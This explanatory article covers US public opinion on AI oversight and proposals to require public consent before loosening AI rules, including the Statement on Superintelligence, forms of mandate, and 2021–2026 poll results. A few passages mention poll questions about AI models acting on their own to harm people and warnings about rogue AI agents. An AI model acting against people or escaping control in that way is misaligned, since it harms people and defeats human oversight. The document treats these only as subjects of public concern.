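# Public Opinion on AI Oversight and the Effect of Requiring a Popular Mandate to Loosen It

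## What it would mean to require public consent before loosening AI oversight

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". The second condition is a mandate requirement, a rule that oversight of AI may not be loosened until the public has approved, by vote or by some other agreed measure. Polls find that most Americans want AI developed more slowly and under stricter oversight, so it is unclear whether the public would ever give its approval or the restriction would stay in place indefinitely.

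The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Writing for FLI, Hardin (2026) listed the first signers in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. FLI released a US poll with the Statement. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, soon reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Statement's website later showed 71,390, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

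The signers did not say how to tell whether there is strong public buy-in. They named no percentage or ballot, and they did not specify whether they meant the public of the United States or of the world. Some of them regarded this as normal for a statement of principle. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes one signer, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote that the statement is "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Max Tegmark, FLI's president, compared the statement to the campaign against child labor, whose supporters could demand a ban before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labor".

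Tegmark has been more specific about the safety condition. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by the podcaster Liron Shapira, he proposed a body modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the US. A company would submit quantitative evidence of harms and benefits, and independent experts with no money at stake would accept or reject it. A rejected company could return with better evidence. Ball, a policy analyst, doubted that such a regime would stay within bounds. The buy-in condition has no comparable outline of who would decide and how, and some supporters don't mention it at all. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

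Other appeals for public consent also leave out how to establish it. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should "democratically decide" the bounds and defaults for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. A coalition that met in New Orleans in January 2026 repeated both of the Statement's conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition added that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society "require democratic support", but gave no procedure for establishing that support.

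### Loosening and the default

Loosening here means any change that lets AI be built or act with fewer restrictions than before. Examples include lifting a ban on superintelligence and dropping a required safety review for an ordinary chatbot. The default is the rule that stays in force if the public does not approve a change.

Requiring a public mandate to loosen AI rules protects only the rules already in place. When Tegmark debated Ball in 2025, he complained that an American company with a finished superintelligence could legally release it because no safety standards applied. A mandate requirement would have protected very little at that time. The Statement's signers want the default to be a prohibition, which would first have to become law. If it did, a mandate requirement would give the public control over whether a whole technology gets built.

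### Forms a mandate could take

A polling threshold would be the least demanding way to require public consent. A law would name a survey question and a level of support, and a regulator would commission the survey. If support fell short, the restriction would stay and the regulator could ask again a few months later. A refusal would therefore have little consequence, but repeated surveys would make an accidental pass more likely. Suppose the threshold is 50%, true support is steady at 48%, and each survey reaches 1,000 people chosen at random. Any one survey then has about an 11% chance of showing 50% or more. If a single pass is enough and the regulator polls eight times, the chance of at least one pass is about 60%. A careful drafter would require several passes in a row. The drafter would also have to fix the wording of the question in advance, since whoever writes it has some influence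 over the answer.

In a simple-majority referendum, officials put the question on a ballot, or citizens do so by petition where the law allows, and more than half of those voting must say yes. The US Constitution does not provide for a national referendum, so an American version would have to work through the states or wait for a constitutional amendment. If voters say no, the default stays in place until someone brings the question back. That can take years, because referendums usually follow the electoral calendar and campaigns cost money.

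A supermajority rule keeps the ballot but raises the threshold above one half. If the law requires two-thirds, a proposal with 60% support fails, and slightly more than a third of voters can keep the default in place. The higher threshold also changes whom the proposers must win over, from the median voter, with half the electorate wanting stricter rules and half looser, to someone who wants stricter rules than about two-thirds of the electorate.

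Approval by an elected legislature moves the decision from voters to their representatives. Legislative leaders usually control the schedule, so they can keep a bill from reaching a vote, which leaves the restriction in place just as a defeat would. Requiring legislative approval adds almost nothing when the restriction is an ordinary statute, because a legislature can already repeal its own statutes. It matters more when a regulator could otherwise relax a rule without consulting anyone. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for democratic support and rejects "unilateral corporate or government decree". It is hard to tell whether a legislative vote would satisfy its signers, since some of them might see a narrow party-line vote as such a decree.

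The loosest form of public consent is an election fought on the issue. A party campaigns on relaxing the rules, wins, and treats the victory as consent. But voters were not asked about the rules separately, and they chose among candidates who also disagree about taxes and immigration. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about AI oversight unless the issue weighed heavily in their decisions. If the party loses, the existing rules normally stay in place until the next election, and the party may decide that the promise lost it votes and drop it.

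### Technical conditions and permanent bans

Some proposals make loosening depend on evidence about safety and don't require public approval. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

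Under such a scheme, the company presents its evidence, and if the answer is no, it improves its safeguards and tries again. Those who want the limit raised can meet the condition through their own work. Under a mandate requirement, they also need the agreement of people who may see no benefit in the change, or who dislike AI for reasons that no safeguard addresses. The Statement's signers ask for both conditions. The public could then block a system that scientists consider safe, but public support would not be enough to release one that scientists consider dangerous.

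The OpenAI proposal also has gaps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is close in spirit to a mandate requirement, but they did not propose a vote on it. The Canadian education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read the whole scheme as an elaborate way of having no limits.

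A permanent ban is at the other end of the range, because its supporters do not promise to lift it once someone has met a test. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Congress could still repeal a permanent ban by passing another law.

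### Quick approval, long delay and indefinite veto

An indefinite veto is a block with no expected end date, either because votes fail or because nobody puts a proposal to a vote. Unlike Sanders's ban, which he wants to be permanent, an indefinite veto can arise even when the people who wrote the rule expected the block to end.

A mandate requirement could lead to three outcomes. In quick approval, the public agrees within a few years of the first serious request, perhaps at the first vote. In long delay, the public agrees only after many years and some failed or postponed votes. In an indefinite veto, no approval is in sight.

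Under a double condition like the Statement's, it is fair to count the delay caused by requiring public consent only from when scientists agree that the technology is safe. Before that, the safety condition would keep the prohibition in place even if every voter wanted it gone. While a restriction lasts, a long delay is also hard to distinguish from an indefinite veto, because nobody in year ten can know whether the public will approve in year twelve or never. Observers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether opinion is moving, whether better safeguards change people's answers, and whether anyone with the power to call a vote expects to win it.

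### How to read the surveys

Much of that evidence comes from opinion surveys, which differ first in how they find respondents. For a probability panel, a polling organization recruits people by random selection from the whole population, for instance by drawing home addresses from a postal list and inviting the people who live there. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online polls, often for small rewards. Opt-in panels are cheaper and faster, but the volunteers may differ from everyone else. If they are more comfortable with technology than the average adult, their answers about AI may not reflect public opinion.

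Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose 60% of adults but only 40% of a sample have no college degree. The pollster counts each non-graduate as 1.5 people and each graduate as two-thirds of a person. If 75% of the non-graduates and 50% of the graduates want slower AI development, the raw result is 60% and the weighted result is 65%. Weighting works for traits the pollster has measured. It cannot correct for volunteers who match the population in age, education and party but are unusually fond of new gadgets.

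The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the truth merely because the pollster questioned a sample instead of everybody. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the pollster reports a range of roughly 47% to 53%. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 of these ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. A subgroup of 250 people has a margin of about 6 points. The difference between two separate surveys of 1,000 has a margin of about 4.4 points, so a 3-point shift from one year to the next may be due to chance. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat. The formula assumes random selection, which opt-in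 panels don't use, so pollsters who quote a margin of error for these panels are assuming that weighting has made the volunteers representative. The margin of error doesn't include errors caused by question wording.

Polls on AI policy commonly use two kinds of question. An agree/disagree question asks the respondent to accept or reject one statement. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, can inflate support for whichever side the pollster chose to write down. A forced-choice question makes the respondent pick between two stated policies, usually with a "not sure" option. This removes the advantage a policy gets from being the only one stated, but people whose view falls between the two policies have to pick the closer one, and the pollster can still make one sound more sensible.

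A poll on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has an agree/disagree item worded much like the Statement. In it, 69% agreed that development of superintelligence should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, with strong public support, and 9% disagreed. Some of the 69% may have agreed only because people tend to agree with statements in surveys. The item also combines two conditions, so the result doesn't show how many of those who agreed cared only about safety and how many insisted on a public vote.

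## What national polls find about the speed and oversight of AI

In 2026 polls, roughly six to seven in ten Americans said AI is moving too fast. People who believe that may still disagree about whether the government should regulate AI more and whether development should slow down or stop. The polls provide good evidence on speed and regulation, but much less on a slowdown or a halt. They also cover only the United States. If the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for buy-in from the whole world, they can show only a small part of whether that condition is met.

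### Whether AI is moving too fast

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 members of its probability panel from February 17 to 23, 2026. It asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and accepted "not sure" as an answer (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). *The Economist* and YouGov, which draws on an opt-in panel, asked about the pace of AI from May 29 to June 1.

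The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel between September 24 and 28. Their question was about the development of AI technology in the United States, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the detailed results.

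| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 17–23 | Probability panel | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | Opt-in panel | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | September 24–28 | Probability panel | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

For YouGov and AP-NORC, the last column is 100% minus the other answers. The three "too fast" figures are within 2 points of each other, less than the 2.9-point margin of error that AP-NORC reports for its own poll. A Fox News poll from early in the year found a slightly lower figure. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reported that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and one in three thought the pace was about right.

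An Economist/YouGov poll of May 9 to 11 found a higher figure, with 71% saying "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". YouGov describes the question as similar to the one it asked three weeks later, when 65% said "too quickly". That 6-point gap is larger than any gap between YouGov's later poll and the two probability polls. Both YouGov polls used the same kind of sample, so the difference must come from something else, such as the wording, chance or a real change in opinion. On this question, there is no sign that people who volunteer for online polls are much fonder of technology than other adults. If they were, YouGov should have found fewer people who think AI is moving too fast.

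The "not sure" option seems to matter more. If the unsure 16% in Pew's poll had split like everyone else, removing the option would have raised the "too fast" share from 63% to 75%. AP-NORC recorded almost nobody without an opinion, yet its "too fast" share was only 64%. Its shares for "about right" and "too slow" were 8 and 6 points higher than Pew's. People with no firm view may therefore tend to say that the pace is about right or too slow when a poll has no "not sure" option. The polls were seven months apart, so some people may also have changed their minds. Either way, the option hardly affects the "too fast" majority but does affect how many people give one of the other two answers.

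Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of respondents thought AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Someone who expected little from AI could be pleasantly surprised by its progress, so the 51% shouldn't be counted as evidence that people want AI to slow down.

### Whether the government should regulate more

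Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability sample of 1,330 citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The center repeated the question with 1,320 adults, most of them the same people, from June 16 to July 19 and published both sets of answers in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

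Other pollsters offered different choices. From March 19 to 23, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults, reached by random dialing, a yes-or-no question about whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. From March 31 to April 2, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 citizens from its opt-in panel five options, from "much more regulated" to "much less regulated", plus "not sure". Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an August survey that compared support for strict regulation because of AI's potential risks with support for minimal regulation to promote innovation.

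| Poll | More or strict regulation | Present level | Less or minimal regulation | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 68% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 74% | 13% | not an option | 13% |
| YouGov, March–April | 75% | 9% | 4% | 11% |
| Rutgers University, August | 59% | not an option | 25% | 16% |

Again, the type of sample explains little. Quinnipiac's random telephone sample and YouGov's volunteers gave almost the same result, while Quinnipiac and Annenberg, which both used probability samples, differ by 6 points. Unsure respondents don't explain that gap either, since excluding them would widen it to 16 points. Support for more regulation would then be 85% in both the Quinnipiac and YouGov polls and 69% in Annenberg's summer poll.

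A likelier cause is how each pollster described the present level of regulation. "About the right amount" is an easy answer for people who haven't thought much about the subject, and 22% of Annenberg's respondents chose it in the summer. Only 9% chose YouGov's nearest equivalent, that AI should "have no change in regulation". Quinnipiac's equivalent was that the government was already doing enough. The Rutgers figure for strict regulation is lower than the others, perhaps because "strictly" is a stronger word than "more" and because the alternative mentioned a benefit.

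In all of these polls, the median voter wants more regulation than exists now. In the polls that offered less regulation as an answer, only 4% to 8% of respondents chose it. A proposal to loosen today's rules would therefore start with very little public support.

The 68% in Annenberg's summer poll does not measure opposition to lifting a ban on superintelligence. The country had no such ban, and those people were comparing the government's record with what they wanted. Suppose half of them would be content with mandatory safety testing. Once a ban was in force, they would want looser rules, as would the 30% who already thought the government had done enough or too much, so 64% of voters would prefer testing to the ban. The polls don't show the real proportion, since "more regulation" can mean anything from a warning label to a prohibition.

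Pollsters have occasionally asked about particular rules, and the answers suggest that many people would accept something well short of a ban. When Quinnipiac University asked about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, 38% wanted the federal government to ban them, 45% wanted it to require disclosure and 11% wanted no federal regulation. In a spring YouGov poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, but only 40% opposed the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, while 31% supported it and 30% weren't sure. Some of those who wanted more regulation may prefer federal rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. According to the center's topline report, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure.

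Many people who like AI also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country over ten years said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. In the center's summer survey, 63% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month said too little, compared with 71% of those who had not used it at all. If familiarity made people want fewer rules, the gap between heavy users and non-users should be much larger. But heavy users chose to use AI often, so the comparison can't show how a skeptic's opinion would change with more use.

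### What people want regulation to protect

AP-NORC's respondents also rated the importance of possible goals for government policy on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

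Respondents could call every goal important, and few people would say they oppose human control of AI. The ranking is more useful than the 8 in 10 figure because it puts innovation and competition with China, two common arguments for moving fast, at the bottom. A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18 made respondents choose which goal regulation should put first, and 80% chose protecting the public interest while 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

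Some people value human control even where AI performs better. Quinnipiac University asked which source people would rely on for medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose the human alone and 81% chose a combination. This result is relevant to any proposal to loosen rules on the grounds that AI has passed a safety test.

### Whether development should slow down or stop

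A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, for example because China might take the lead. Two polls from 2025 included such a trade-off. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which voters chose between a careful approach that manages potential risks to the country and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement.

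The Harris question made the slow option easy to choose because it linked speed with mistakes. The Fox question presented a lead over China as a benefit of speed, and respondents still chose the careful approach by four to one. The Fox result is therefore better evidence that the public would give up a benefit for the sake of caution. Neither question mentioned the present pace, so a voter who thinks companies are already careful could choose the careful approach without wanting any change.

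CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, provides the best recent evidence on whether Americans want to slow or stop AI development. It found that they want to slow it but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for restrictions of this sort, which is a reason to look closely at its questions. Its result seems to conflict with the CBS headline, but both can be right because the institute asked about expert-level and superhuman AI, whereas the CBS headline concerns AI development in general. The institute's pause would also end once safety was proven, so someone could support it and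 still reject a permanent stop.

The institute's survey suggests that respondents did not see a pause as the end of AI. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. If everybody answered both questions, at least a third of the sample supported both slow development and an immediate pause. They probably saw a pause as a step toward regulated development, or as another way of asking for caution. The prohibition in the poll on the Pro-Human AI Declaration's website was also temporary. None of these results shows majority support for a permanent ban like the one Senator Sanders has proposed.

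Most Americans also do not accept the gravest argument for stopping. In the Economist/YouGov poll of late May, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. The claim comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, though YouGov presented it without a name. In the same poll, 65% agreed with a statement from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up new ways of doing things that people cannot imagine today. Since 65% also said AI was advancing too quickly, at least 30% of respondents must have held both opinions.

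That overlap also helps explain why some polls look friendlier to AI than others. In July 2026 the polling company HarrisX found that 56% of 2,011 registered voters had a favorable view of AI and 36% an unfavorable one, Barrab reported in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*. In March, 80% of the adults in the Quinnipiac University poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 18% were not. HarrisX's favorable majority must include many people who like AI and also worry about it. A campaign to loosen restrictions could try to win over those voters, but their favorable opinion of AI doesn't mean they would vote for fewer rules.

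### Differences by party, age and gender

Democrats are more worried about the speed of AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies between polls. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too quickly. In the YouGov poll of late May, the figures were 71% for Democrats, 66% for Republicans and 59% for independents. The gap between the parties was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll and 5 in the YouGov poll, mostly because the Republican figures differed by 12 points.

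Chance alone probably can't explain the 12-point difference among Republicans. Opinion may have moved between May and September. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has cited China in pushing back against slowing AI development, and some Republicans may have followed him. The Republicans who volunteer for YouGov's panel may also differ from those NORC recruits at random. If Republicans did follow the president, a future vote on loosening oversight could depend a good deal on which party proposes it.

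Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the Republican majority is small. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. In the spring, the figures were 77% and 53%. The spring sample included about 510 Republicans, so their margin of error is between 5 and 6 points after allowing for weighting, and the 53% alone does not establish a majority. The Quinnipiac University poll makes a Republican majority more likely, since 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough, along with 88% of Democrats and 80% of independents. Annenberg's spring figures for independents conflict, with 72% in its press release and 61% in the later topline. The topline group contained only 162 people, too few to say much about independents.

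Part of the party gap may come from asking people to judge a government that Trump leads. When Fox News asked voters whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest, Balara reported. Labow found that similar shares of both parties in the AP-NORC poll rated human control, protection of workers and innovation as important. But the environment mattered more to Democrats, and competition with other countries mattered more to Republicans.

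Age has no consistent effect on views of AI. Younger adults are more pessimistic about what AI will do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Ortutay and Sanders also report that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 and over. But YouGov found that younger adults were more likely to say AI was advancing at about the right pace (28% of those under 45, compared with 18% of older adults).

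Polls differ on which age group most wants AI regulated. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of those under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 49 and 70% of those aged 65 and over. In the Fox News poll, 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought it was urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30. The older group was also more likely to choose the public interest over innovation, by 88% to 66%. Fox interviewed only registered voters, unlike the other pollsters, which may explain some of the difference. A referendum's result would depend on who votes, and the Fox poll suggests that older voters would be harder to persuade to relax the rules.

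Women worry more than men about AI, but most of both think the government should do more to regulate it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, and 61% of women but 49% of men thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. However, 75% of women and 72% of men said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Expectations also differed by income. Among people in households earning more than $200,000, 52% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, twice the share in households earning less than $50,000. Yet 75% of the richer group and 74% of the poorer group said the government was not doing enough.

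### How much the issue weighs with voters

These majorities show which side people take, but the polls poorly measure salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people when they vote. The Fox News poll in May comes fairly close. In it, 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. But voters could answer without weighing AI against prices, health care or crime, and those who find AI regulation urgent may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

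In the spring YouGov survey, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. Most supporters of more regulation therefore held the stronger preference, which would make their majority harder to reduce than if most of them were lukewarm. In the same survey, however, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, while only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were very or somewhat concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. People vote on the state of the country as well as on their own circumstances, so these results do not prove that AI is a minor issue for them.

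In December 2025 CBS News (2025) asked whether the Trump administration was focusing too much, too little or about the right amount on several issues. On promoting AI development, 45% said too much, 43% the right amount and 12% not enough. Discontent was wider on tariffs, where 59% said too much, and on lowering prices, where 73% said not enough. These figures suggest that AI had caused less displeasure than the cost of living, though they measure dissatisfaction with the administration rather than the importance of each issue.

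AI also divided voters less by party than other issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than on any other area. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to think Harris would have done better on AI, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. By September, Labow reports, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither.

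Voters who see little difference between the parties on AI can't easily use an election to approve or reject looser rules. This weakens the loosest form of mandate, in which a party treats its election victory as consent to loosen them. A separate ballot question would avoid this problem, but if AI is a low priority for voters, many people with mild opinions may not bother to vote on it, and the result would then depend more on those who feel strongly. The parties may become easier to tell apart. Ortutay and Sanders observed in October that AI data centers had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections.

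## How steady the answers have been from 2021 to 2026

If the majority for stricter oversight were already shrinking, requiring a popular mandate would probably only delay looser rules. Tracking that majority requires polls that repeat the same question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that comparable data on AI are rare. The few series that exist show that concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has since stayed level or risen. None of the series that go back to 2023 includes a question about whether rules should be stricter, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would vote on loosening the rules.

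### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest series. It asks respondents whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the result for each year.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
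|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Strictly speaking, the series starts in December 2022, because the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center 2026, topline report). According to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the answer options were the same and Pew treats the results as one trend. The wording change probably made little difference, since the 2021 and 2022 figures are 1 point apart.

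The 14-point jump in the "more concerned" share came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Pew worded the question the same way both times. The middle answer lost 10 points and "more excited" lost 5. Since then the "more concerned" share has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be due to chance.

Americans did not, on average, oppose AI development before the jump. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey that asked Americans nearly every week from 2020 through 2022 how much they opposed or supported it. In 82 weeks, the average answer never fell below the midpoint of the scale. In Pew's figures for those years, twice as many people were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned, which means many Americans must have supported AI development while worrying about it.

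Other pollsters have shorter series. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University asks the same about people's day-to-day lives. Fox News has asked registered voters since 2023 how concerned they are about AI. YouGov (2025) has repeatedly asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative, and asks workers whether they are concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI. The April 2025 Quinnipiac figure below comes from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which reported an 11-point rise over the following year.

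| Question | Earlier answers | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in May 2026 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI (Fox News) | 56% in 2023, 63% in December 2025 | 66% in March 2026 |
| Negative effects on society (YouGov) | 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025 | 46% in April 2026 |
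| Workers concerned about their own job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 | 36% in April 2026 |

The series show different trends for 2025. YouGov's negative share rose by 13 points in the six months to June, while Pew's total barely changed between August 2024 and June 2025. Gallup says attitudes improved over the two years to 2025. Unlike YouGov, Pew and Gallup use probability panels, but they also offer a middle answer that mentions both good and bad. People who are becoming gloomier may choose that answer before they move to the negative one. None of the five questions in the table shows a clear fall in the share of worried people since the pollster first asked it.

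Expectations about jobs have also become more negative. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Views about people's own work have changed less consistently. YouGov's measure of personal worry has hardly moved in three years, but the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 30% of employed adults were concerned about AI making their job obsolete, up from 21% in 2025 and 24% in 2023. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026.

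Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has fallen slightly. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 39% of voters in Fox News polls expressed confidence in 2023 and 36% in January 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Fox News (2025) also found that 53% of voters thought AI would change life in the United States a lot in the next few years, up from 43% two years earlier.

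### Opposition to data centers

Opinion has changed fastest on local data centers. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose slightly. Both of these changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

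Polls by Politico and the research company Public First found a similar swing on data centers. Opposition to having a data center within 3 miles of home rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, and support fell from 37% to 24%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Opposition rose among both Harris and Trump voters, but much more among Harris voters.

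Views of AI in general can therefore stay steady while views on a particular AI policy move by 12 points or more in a few months. A vote on loosening oversight would also be about a particular policy, so its result could differ considerably from what the slow-moving national series suggest. The data center polls show that the change need not favor looser rules.

### The wish to slow AI down, in 2023 and now

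The best-known early figure on slowing AI comes from a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for caution. In that survey, 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% to speed it up (AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*). Campaigners still quote the 72%, but it reflects opinion in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

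It was also on the high side for 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, lists a Public First poll that offered continuing at around the same pace as an option. In that poll, 39% chose this option, 33% wanted to slow AI development and 11% wanted to accelerate it.

The most similar current question is in a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The combined 77% is 5 points above the 2023 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questions differ and the 2023 respondents were voters rather than all adults. Quinnipiac also asked its question after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Still, large majorities chose a slower pace in both polls, and the difference in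 wording is very unlikely to have hidden a sharp turn in favor of speed.

### Whether familiarity softens opposition

People sometimes grow less afraid of a technology as they use it. If this happens with AI, opposition to loosening oversight should fade even without a campaign. Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use grew from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but the survey question changed from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do. Someone who tried one once and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but perhaps not in 2026, so the real growth may be larger.

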